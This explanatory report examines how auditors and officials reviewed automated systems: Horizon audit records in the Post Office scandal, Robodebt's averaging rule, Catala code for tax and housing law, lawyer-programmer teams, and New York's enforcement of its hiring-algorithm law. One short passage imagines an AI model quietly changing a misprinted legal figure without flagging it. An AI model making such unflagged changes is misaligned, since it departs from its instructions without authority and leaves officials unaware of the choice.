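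The experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. Its barrister argued that nobody could sensibly "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, and Fraser both accepted that this would be too slow and expensive for routine corrections. But Fraser held that the Post Office should have read the data whenever it disagreed with a subpostmaster about what had happened, and certainly in any criminal case. Reading the data did not break the seal, which was there to stop people writing to the store.

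### A phone bill in Lepton

On 4 October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch in West Yorkshire withdrew £80, used it to pay a £76.09 phone bill and took £3.91 in change. Some weeks later he came back from holiday to find his phone cut off, because the bill payment had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office charged the subpostmaster £76.09. He paid, but he denied reversing the bill payment and hired a forensic accountant to clear his name. Lepton is a test of the records rather than a wrongful conviction, because nobody prosecuted him.

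In *Response to Spot Report SR001*, the Fujitsu engineer Jenkins (2013) reconstructed the morning from the system's logs. The logs use Greenwich Mean Time, so the table adds an hour to match the branch's clock.

| Local time | Session | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:56 | 537802 | Another transaction goes through normally |
| 10:32:52 | 537803 | Bill payment of £76.09, withdrawal of £80, change of £3.91 |
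| Next few minutes | 537803 | The counter tries four times to save the session to the data centre over a mobile connection and marks every attempt as failed |
| 10:37:19 | – | The subpostmaster's user ID logs on again |
| 10:37:44 | 537805 | Horizon reverses the bill payment and the change, and records £80 as paid out in cash |

One of the four attempts had worked. When the subpostmaster logged on again, Horizon compared the last session saved at the data centre (537803) with the last one the counter had recorded as complete (537802). The numbers differed, so a recovery routine cancelled the bill payment, which it could not confirm, and left the bank withdrawal in place.

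Helen Rose, a fraud analyst in the Post Office's security team, looked into the subpostmaster's denial. In Credence, she found a reversal under his user ID with the code for an "existing reversal" (Rose, 2013, *Horizon data, Lepton SPSO 191320*). A clerk makes that kind of reversal by typing in the number of the original session, so the code implied that he had done it deliberately. She asked Jenkins, who told her that the system had made the reversal. There were three versions of the event, each with different contents.

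| Record | What it contained about the reversal | How an investigator could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | The subpostmaster's user ID and the code for an existing reversal | From the Post Office's own system |
| Standard ARQ extract | A reversal in one spreadsheet and, in a second one, an event at the same time marking session 537803 as recovered | By request to Fujitsu, with 24 a month at no extra charge |
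| Raw logs | Counter mode 118, the code for recovery by the system, plus the type of connection and the failed attempts to save | From a Fujitsu engineer; Fujitsu did not normally supply or examine them |

Credence therefore lacked the one field that showed whether the system or the clerk had acted. The standard extract lacked it too, although someone who knew about recovery could work out which had acted by matching the two spreadsheets. Rose could see the recovery once she had the extract, but she asked Jenkins whether she would have recognised it without their earlier conversation. He replied that it might not be easy to tell from the standard spreadsheet.

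She rightly warned that the Post Office used the basic extracts as evidence in court, and that if its staff did not know which extra reports to ask for, "we would not be giving a true picture". She suggested a separate code for system reversals, and Jenkins said that adding a column to the spreadsheet would be relatively simple. In her report of 12 June 2013, she recommended formally requesting the change in both Fujitsu's data and Credence.

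Rose wrote that she fully believed Horizon was working as it should, and Jenkins had told her the same about this incident. Fraser called that view "entirely wrong", because an accounting system should not leave a customer or a subpostmaster out of pocket in this way.

### Questions for a trained reader

The reviewer in the benefit case had to ask whose key had signed an entry. At Lepton, the equivalent question is whether a user ID on a reversal shows that the user made it or only that the user was logged on. An investigator who knew to ask this would have asked Fujitsu for the transactions, the events spreadsheet and the field that records how each entry came about.

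Some of the clues could be spotted without technical knowledge. The session numbers jump from 537803 to 537805, and the subpostmaster had pointed out a break in the sequence. Rose's summary also puts the reversal of the bill payment at 10:37, five minutes before the payment itself at 10:42. The logs show the payment at 10:32, so 10:42 is almost certainly a typing error, but Fraser quoted it unchanged in his judgment six years later.

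A careful reader would also have looked for evidence outside Horizon. If the customer had handed over £76.09 for a bill that the system then cancelled, the till should have been £76.09 over. The count that evening was £62.84 over. That fits the subpostmaster's story fairly well but does not prove it, since Jenkins had no logs for the previous day and could not tell whether the till had balanced at the start of the day.

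The documents conflict on who lost money, and the cash matters to that question too. The Post Office's finance centre said the branch had lost nothing, because the charge cancelled out the surplus. Fraser thought the Post Office had received money it was not entitled to. The figures in the logs give some support to the finance centre's view, but Credence had still attributed the reversal to a man who had not made it.

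It is hardest to distinguish what a log contains from what an expert infers from it. In January 2013 Jenkins told Rose that the events table had no sign of the receipt that Horizon should have printed when the connection failed. He thought the counter might have crashed, in which case the clerk might not have been told what to do. In March, having examined the raw logs, he wrote that Horizon would have printed three copies of that receipt and that the subpostmaster must have known of the problem. The four attempts to save support part of this, because the third and fourth would only have followed if someone had pressed "Retry". But his claim about the receipts was a deduction from how the software was designed to behave. An auditor should ask which entry records the printing. If there isn't one, the subpostmaster's denial may still be true.

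An investigator who read one branch's data perfectly would still have missed many bugs. In November 1999 a branch in Dungannon had a discrepancy of £43,000. Fujitsu's staff, who had far more data than any investigator, called it a one-off and did not expect to find a fault. They traced the cause, totals missing from the accounts, only in July 2000, after similar cases at other branches. Investigators also needed Fujitsu's fault tickets and its log of known errors, which contained the evidence linking such cases.

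The labels on the tickets were unreliable. Fujitsu closed a 1999 ticket as an "Administrative Response" even though a "known software error" had inflated a branch's balance by more than £1 million. It used the same label in 2011 for a fault that made withdrawn stock reappear in branch accounts. An auditor who counted tickets by their closing category would have greatly undercounted software faults.

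Coyne and his team went through about 7,500 tickets and error logs. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, read roughly a tenth as many and relied on the system's design and on statistics. He found some bugs that the Post Office had not admitted, but Fraser rejected his conclusions. Both men were IT specialists, so the difference in their conclusions came from which records they chose to read and, in Fraser's view, from Worden's readiness to accept Fujitsu's account.

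### What the inquiry has published

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first of six volumes in July 2025, covering the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote in July that the other five were still some months away and would appear together. They had not appeared by the end of November, so the inquiry has made no findings yet on how the Post Office trained its auditors and investigators.

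Stephen Bradshaw, who investigated subpostmasters, told the inquiry in January 2024 that he was not technically minded and expected to hear about problems with Horizon from people above him. Williams, commenting on how the investigators behaved, said subpostmasters would have found the experience "troubling at best and harrowing at worst" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

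The *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) says that Post Office auditors visited branches to check the accounts, cash and stock. A count could show that a till held £2,000 less than Horizon's figure, but not whether cash was missing or the figure was wrong. When a subpostmaster blamed the software, the auditor needed a second record to check that figure against, and the audit store was the obvious place to look.

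The first volume estimates that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* (2025) reports, citing the volume, that only 50 to 60 of about 1,000 prosecutions did not end in conviction and that 236 people went to prison. News reports often give a lower figure of more than 700 convictions, probably because it covers only the cases that the Post Office brought itself. Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

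Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that the redress schemes had settled 87% of claims by late October 2026, at a cost of more than £1.7 billion. People who were wrongly prosecuted have until next summer to apply. A police investigation is also under way. Rowe reported in November, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, that officers had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution.

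### How much was lack of skill

Lack of skill played a part, but probably not the largest one. A short course could have taught the investigators who took Credence at face value what it left out. Rose learned this from a few emails in about two weeks. What happened to her report reflects more on the Post Office than on its analysts.

She forwarded the exchange to two colleagues and said she wasn't sure where to take it (*Email chain from Helen Rose to Angela Van-Den-Bogerd, Elaine Spencer*, 2013). She offered to try to get a change request, but thought they might need to challenge deeper problems with the data. Two days after she finished her report, an investigator, Dave Posnett, sent it to Rodric Williams, a Post Office lawyer. The covering email, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), described a "remote possibility" of a problem with using the data in prosecutions. Their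 email thread, which the inquiry released in 2024, shows that Posnett was still asking for a reply on 2 July.

Van Den Bogerd, by then a senior director, told the High Court in 2019 that she did not believe anyone had acted on the proposed change. In her written evidence, which she had prepared with the help of ten people, she said Coyne was wrong to claim that Horizon, rather than the subpostmaster, had issued the Lepton reversal. Under cross-examination she agreed that it was "definitely generated by the system". She had received Rose's emails on this point, so not knowing how to read a log is a weak explanation for her earlier statement.

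Some auditors had noticed problems much earlier. In June 2001 a Post Office audit of the Craig-y-Don branch run by Alan Bates, who later led the subpostmasters' campaign, recorded that nobody could assess the cash correctly because Horizon intermittently added the previous day's holdings to the daily declaration. Fraser also found tickets for faults that auditors or visiting engineers had seen happen but that Fujitsu still attributed to user error. In these cases, people with more power over the outcome set aside evidence that others had read correctly.

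Fujitsu and the Post Office also withheld information. Fujitsu's staff debated whether to tell the Post Office and subpostmasters about particular faults, and the company did not hand over 5,000 entries from its known error log until September 2019, after the trial had ended. In a letter published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a prosecution barrister gave Rose's report to a defendant's lawyers and reminded them not to share it with anyone but their client. English law restricts what a defendant may do with such material, so the reminder was not improper in itself, but it meant that those lawyers could not alert other defendants.

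The law made the missing information more damaging. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that the computer was operating properly, but Parliament repealed it just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. After the repeal, subpostmasters had to point to a fault, but Fujitsu held the fault records. As with the missing score in the constructed benefit rule, the missing information counted against the person who could not supply it. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025.

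A better-trained investigator could have weakened the presumption in individual cases by obtaining and disclosing the raw logs. Training would have done less to change managers who preferred not to look. In 2013 a subpostmaster reported a phantom cheque in his accounts and said he had evidence. Andrew Winn, whose job included resolving branch accounting problems, replied to colleagues that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things". In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's allegations about Horizon. A manager called for an urgent review but told the team to stand down later the same day. The Post Office blacked out the part of the email that might have explained why.

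## Checking a coded rule against the law: Robodebt and French housing benefit

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded money back from people who, by its calculations, had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. Like Horizon, it involved no AI. The Post Office investigators made mistakes about records of what a computer had done, whereas a Robodebt debt could be false even when the records were accurate, because the rule calculated income in a way the statute did not allow.

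### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian social security law, an unemployed person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. The tax office's data mostly gave one total per employer for the year. Robodebt compared that total with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, and asked them to go online and explain any difference. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from years before, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

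Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. The rule divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without pay.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit's rates. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. An income of A$1,000 is A$850 above that threshold, so the software reduces the benefit by A$425. Because the person received the full A$550, the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525, although the person owes nothing.

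The table compares this person with two others who also received the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Neither of them reported any earnings.

| Earnings over the year | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Real overpayment | Debt under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights off benefit | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
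| A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | A$2,000 | A$7,150 | A$5,525 |

The annual total is A$26,000 for all three, so no software could distinguish them using that figure alone. Averaging gives the right answer only for the second person, whose earnings are steady. A department that tested its program only on people with steady earnings would have found nothing wrong, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year rarely have steady earnings.

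A register of rule versions, which exposed the outdated threshold in the constructed benefit case, would not have exposed the fault in Robodebt. The software ran the version the department had approved, used figures the tax office had supplied, and divided them correctly. The department's rule conflicted with the Social Security Act, so finding the fault meant reading both.

The scheme also shifted the job of producing evidence to claimants. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* says the system differed first in how the department established facts and in the quality of information it was prepared to base decisions on. Staff had previously asked employers for pay records in many such cases. Under the new scheme, claimants had to find the records themselves, and if they couldn't, the system used averaged income instead.

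### What the reviewers examined

The Ombudsman's office investigated in early 2017, after a wave of complaints. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Acting Ombudsman Glenn (2017) criticised how the department had planned and tested the system and how it dealt with claimants. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) summed up the findings as inadequate testing, even worse staff training, and the department's use of averaging despite knowing it was risky.

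He was much milder about the calculation itself. According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017), he found that the data matching worked well and that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". That was true if the claimant entered the correct pay for each fortnight. He also accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. For the first person in the table, the department had only the A$26,000 figure, so a debt of A$5,525 was accurate by this standard.

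Glenn made eight recommendations to improve the system's usability, transparency and fairness, and the department agreed to all of them. In a follow-up in April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" in carrying them out. The government lost the central legal point in the Federal Court that November. The Ombudsman's office had checked twice whether the department was running the scheme properly, but neither report settled whether the Act allowed averaging.

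Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had doubted as early as 2014 that averaging was lawful, and the later Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal basis. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on an Australian law blog, notes that the final report also made damning comments about the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

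The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported on 7 July 2023 with 57 recommendations and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its central finding, as summarised by Australia's banking regulator in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), was that the results were inaccurate and the scheme did not comply with the law's provisions on calculating income. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government that set up the inquiry puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

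In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, and it settled a class action. The Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. The government had to refund about A$751 million that it had collected from some 381,000 people, and it paid another A$112 million in place of interest and compensation. After the inquiry revealed how much officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

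### What a better-trained reviewer could have caught

A reviewer could have caught the averaging without reading any code, by using the section of the Act on fortnightly income to work out one test case with uneven earnings by hand, like the first row of the table. The reviewer would then have asked the department which provision allowed it to use an annual average instead. Glenn's team had the business rules, so lack of access to the software was not the obstacle.

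Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears individual benefit appeals, ruled against averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not lodge the appeals that would have taken the question to a higher level and made it public. The department cancelled or recalculated the debt in each case and went on averaging for everybody else.

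Training would have helped the Ombudsman's office ask a better question in 2017, and an unfavourable answer in a public report might have ended the scheme two years sooner. Training would have done little for the department, where the doubts were already on file. Even so, the Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the scheme existed to save money. A clear finding of unlawfulness would probably have been harder to ignore than eight recommendations on usability.

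### Writing the code beside the law

The Robodebt check was easy because the rule was one line of arithmetic. Tax and benefit law usually has layers of exceptions, and a reviewer has to find the code for each one. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed to make this possible. The programmer copies the statute into the file and writes the code for each paragraph directly underneath it, so a lawyer can check the code against the law.

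Their running example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from selling one's home. Paragraph (a) gives the exemption. Paragraph (b)(1) caps it at $250,000, (b)(2) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and (b)(3) cancels the whole exemption if the seller used it on another sale in the previous two years. Legislators normally write this way, with the general case first and the exceptions later. Most programming languages push the programmer into the opposite order, with the special cases first and a catch-all at the end, and by then the code no longer follows the text. Catala keeps the order of the law. Slightly simplified, the two rules on the cap look like this:

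```
LAW   (b)(1)     The excluded gain shall not exceed $250,000.
CODE  definition cap equals $250,000

LAW   (b)(2)(A)  For certain joint returns, substitute $500,000.
CODE  exception
      definition cap
        under condition joint_return and requirements_met
        consequence equals $500,000
```

A reviewer can go through such a file paragraph by paragraph, looking for legal provisions that haven't been coded and for code that has no legal basis. The second check would have been a problem for Robodebt, because its averaging formula would have had to go under a section of the Social Security Act, and no section provided for it.

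The team has a programmer write the Catala code while a lawyer sits alongside, explains the legal text and raises objections. Lawyers are not expected to write Catala themselves. This replaces an arrangement the team heard about in interviews at a large French administration. There, lawyers write a specification, programmers spend hours on the phone asking what it means, and lawyers then write test cases, which are fewer and poorer when money is short. Pair work is also slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of section 121, although that part contains the core rules and the most common exceptions.

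They also proved mathematically that the main steps of Catala's compiler, the program that turns Catala into ordinary code, preserve its meaning. The proof does not cover the translation of the statute into Catala. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022), Merigoux makes the programmer responsible for that translation, which has to capture both the letter and the intent of the law.

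Their trial on French family benefits shows that reading source code can catch errors that test cases miss. The team coded the whole calculation, which is set out in 27 articles of the social security code and various orders, and ran test cases through both their program and the government's online simulator. Every result they could compare matched. They found a mistake only when they read the simulator's source code, which applied an income cap to families with one child in the overseas territories, although the cap does not apply to them. No test case had covered such a family. The maintainers corrected the code after the team told them.

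### Can lawyers read it?

COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an entry in a research project's catalogue of legal technology, lists readability by non-experts as one of Catala's central claims. The developers tested this on 18 master's students in law at a Paris university, none of whom had ever programmed. The students heard a 30-minute talk about the project and a 15-minute briefing on section 121, then had ten minutes to read the code and answer five questions. After a 15-minute discussion with the developers, they answered the same questions again. The last question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said and nothing more.

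The code did not match the law, because the developers had planted an error by changing a "less than or equal to" sign to "greater than or equal to". In the second round, seven students answered that it did match, though two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course. For an audit office it is less encouraging, because five people were ready to vouch for faulty code. Most of the others were right not to certify it, but the developers attributed their reluctance to unfamiliarity with American tax law, and there is no count of how many had seen the error.

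The developers concede that the test was small and informal. It also had no comparison group reading the same rule in an ordinary language. Still, it suggests that reading code and finding a mistake in it are separate skills, because more students said they understood the code after the discussion, but few found the reversed sign. A course for auditors could easily copy the design by planting several errors of different kinds in code for a law the participants already know and counting how many they find.

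### Choices nobody noticed in French housing benefit

Housing benefit in France goes to more than 5.5 million recipients and costs about €18 billion a year. It has six modes of calculation, four formulas and many special cases. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) set out to compare the program that calculates the benefit with the law in *Règles, calcul et politique*. The study combined programming with methods from sociology, Alauzen's field.

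They could not use either of the two programs run by the CNAF, the national family benefits fund. Cristal, which dates from about 1997, is public, but it was written in COBOL, an old business programming language, with a tool that made the published code unreadable. The fund had not published the other program, which dates from about 2018. So they wrote their own version of the calculation from the legal texts.

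| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Laws and regulations collected | 106 pages |
| Code written | 7,000 lines |
| Finished document, with law and code interleaved | 285 pages |
| Programming by a lawyer and a programmer together | 50 hours |
| Legal research and other programming tasks | 120 hours |
| Total work | 1.5 to 2 person-months |

That is very little work for an €18 billion benefit, and an audit office could spare the time. The skills are harder to find, since one of the pair had invented the language.

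Writing out each rule forced the two researchers to notice decisions that programmers had made on their own. For instance, the application form asks for the date on which a pregnancy began. That is medical information, and the researchers think the programmers wanted it because it made the calculation easier. The form also simplifies the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people, and one borderline case seems to be decided in the applicant's favour without anyone having noticed. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the full account of the study, sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". None of them looks like a bug, and a program can pass all its tests even when its form includes a question that has no basis in the law.

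The law also contained mistakes. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The researchers reported both errors, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. Programmers routinely correct such errors when they write the code, which is sensible. Code and law can therefore differ for good reasons, and a reviewer who finds a difference has to ask which is wrong.

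Because Cristal was unreadable, the researchers could not count how often the fund's program pays the wrong amount. The fund's IT department answered few of their questions. They had more success with the officials who supervise the fund, and interviewed ten people from the housing, budget and social security administrations.

The researchers found that engineers, not lawyers, write the housing benefit regulations. If the fund replies that its software cannot carry out a draft rule, the engineers rewrite the rule. The supervising ministries cannot see the program's source code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. They set the fund's targets for improvement, but the fund chooses what those targets are. The researchers therefore built the officials a simulator that explains each step of a calculation and cites the legal provision behind it. An official could use it to work out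 independently what a claimant should get and ask the fund about any difference.

### Why teams don't see their own mistakes

Pairing a lawyer with a programmer is the usual recommendation for this kind of work, and Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested how well it works in *Code-ifying the Law*. They formed 15 teams from 19 people with training in computing and six law students. Five programmers worked alone, four teams had two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to practise on a warm-up task and then turn a short passage of American bankruptcy law into a program that advises people in debt.

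The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. The task included three kinds: debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, support owed to a child or former spouse, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". A person may have any combination of these, and courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment.

| Team | Correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt | Wrong or incomplete advice |
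|---|---|---|
| Programmers only (9 teams) | 1 | 8 |
| Programmer and law student (6 teams) | 1 | 5 |

There were too few teams for the difference between the rows to be meaningful. Some tools showed no more questions once a user mentioned child support, so a person who also had a student loan never learned that the loan might be cancelled. Several teams of programmers believed that people could get rid of a fraud debt by enrolling as students and borrowing money. One pair said this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text meant.

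The programmers thought the task was easy and spent a median of seven minutes researching the law, against 31 for the law students. The mixed teams' errors arose at a different step, when the law students passed the law on to the programmers. The law students mostly understood the passage, but many of their written outlines and flowcharts left out what should happen when someone had two kinds of debt, so the programmers guessed. Some programmers then treated the outline as final and resisted corrections that their partner made aloud.

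Nobody caught the errors at the end because testing had become the programmer's job. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in it. In another case, a programmer hit an error, tried again with slightly different answers, saw no error and said the program worked, and the law student agreed to hand it in. A thorough test would have needed only eight cases, because there were three kinds of debt, each present or absent. A law student could have written down the right advice for all eight before the programmer started.

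In the successful mixed team, the law student asked what each file was for and learned enough to write instructions in "if … else" form. The programmer asked about the court cases, and both kept checking that the other had understood.

"Undue hardship" caused a second kind of error. None of the programmers' teams recognised it as a vague term that judges interpret, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. All the law students did, but five of the six made the term stricter than it is in court so that a computer could apply it. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. A reviewer who finds a numerical limit in a program should therefore look for the same number in the law.

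When asked afterwards whether court clerks could use their program to decide real cases, 15 of the 19 computing participants said yes. All six law students said no, as did the two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partner. Participants who knew more about the law were less confident in the program, so a developer's assurance is of little use to an auditor unless the auditor also knows who checked the program and how.

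The participants were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to firms with big budgets, long schedules and proper testing. Government projects do not always have those, and according to earlier research cited in the paper, contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to make a lower bid.

Even careful people code the same law differently. In *ICAIL 2021*, the legal-technology blogger gauntlet173 describes an experiment in which three people separately coded the same legislation. Only 16% of their rules were similar in the first week and 38% in the second, by a measure the researchers considered rough. An auditor who writes an independent version, as the French team did, should expect many differences from the official program and will need time to work out which ones change anybody's payment.

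### When an AI model writes the code

Language models can now write much of the code for legal rules. In 2025 researchers had models write Catala from French tax law, some after seeing a few examples and others after extra training, and concluded that automating the work looked feasible. That year the team behind the Digital Government Hub ran trials on American food assistance and Medicaid rules. The models did better with the right policy documents and a fixed template than with a plain request, and people who knew the programmes still had to check the output. Models have since improved so much at programming that the 2025 error rates are a poor guide to those of late 2026.

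As code becomes cheaper to write, more of the work shifts to reviewing it. A department could have a model write the same benefit rule several times and look closely wherever the versions disagree. Three human coders provide roughly the same check but cost much more. Agreement between the model's versions would be weaker evidence than agreement between human coders, because copies of one model may share a misreading. As in Chernov's tests, the expected answers should come from someone else, in this case a person who has read the law but has not seen the code.

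The French misprint is a good example of what a human reviewer still has to do. If a model copies €459 from the order, it follows the law as published but overstates the amount nearly eightfold. If it changes the figure to €59.47 without flagging the change, the amount is right, but the model has departed from a legal text without anyone's authority. The official in charge needs to know that there was a choice, and can't learn this just from seeing the program run without errors.

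## New York City's hiring algorithm law: two reviews of the same 32 companies

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish test results for some of the software they use to choose staff. The city's consumer agency, which enforces this law, checked what 32 companies had published and found one problem. State auditors then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. This appears to provide the comparison missing from Horizon and Robodebt, where no second team of officials reviewed the same files. Unlike those two systems, many hiring tools use machine learning, but the New York reviewers mostly saw tables of results, not the software.

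### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, ranking, label or recommendation, if this output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in screening applicants or candidates for promotion. Under rules written by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), assistance is substantial only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion.

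Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool. Suppose two companies buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. Neither has to publish its weights, so an official could not tell from their websites which one needs an audit.

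A *bias audit* tests whether a tool selects or scores people of different sexes or races at different rates. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if it gives scores, the share that scores above the median. A group's *impact ratio* is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

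US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. According to DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. DCWP does not approve the auditors.

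The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the data source, the figures for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice of the tool and the qualities it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer need not provide one. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of illegal use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost roughly $550,000.

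### What each team found

The New York State Comptroller, the state's elected chief auditor, published the comparison in December 2025 in an audit of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the auditors called that enforcement "ineffective". Agency staff had not used the agency's Enforcement Workbook, which sets out a formal procedure, or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

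Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concern the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so has a commercial interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations. To test the complaint process, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the agency, but doesn't give the number of calls. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

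The agency could therefore learn little from the small number of complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that it had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

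In its reply to the audit, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to researching why complaints were so rare, looking systematically for violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found.

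### Was it a lack of skill?

Even if only five of the 17 possible violations were real, the agency, with its one finding, would still have missed at least four. By the sampling arithmetic for the benefit log, a reader who overlooks four faults in five needs to read about five times as many files as one who overlooks none.

But the teams differed in more than skill. Reviewers with less time for each company will find less, and the agency said it was short of resources. Its staff also worked without the workbook. The teams had different incentives too, since an agency has to act on any violation it finds. Mayuga described her agency as taking an "education-first approach" to the law. The Comptroller's staff were testing the agency's work, so anything it had missed counted as a finding for them.

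The two teams may have read different documents. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Some pages could have changed if the Comptroller's staff looked months after the agency did. The 17 remain "potential" because no tribunal has ruled on them, and the true number may never be known because the agency declined to investigate them all.

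A fairer test would cost relatively little. The agency could give the 32 files, as they stood on one date, to staff who have not seen the Comptroller's list. Half would use the workbook and half would not, with the same time limit. If the group with the workbook found many more problems, the agency would mostly need to enforce its own procedure. If both groups found few, it would need to train its staff or hire specialists.

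My guess would be that it needs some of both, and the unused technology office is the reason. -- 

an official has to know enough to recognise a technical question before taking it to a technical office. The training that the agency promised, according to DLA Piper, covers the handling of complaints across its divisions. For reading the audits themselves, it promised better reviews and more consultation.

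### Hard to find, even for researchers

The agency took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, whose researchers had been searching for bias audits online. Their studies show how much work the search took.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the research team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages. They found the documents in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31% were.

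The researchers explain why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring algorithm, might use one in a way the law does not cover, or might have sent its notices by email. It might also be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others sent audit reports that the search had missed.

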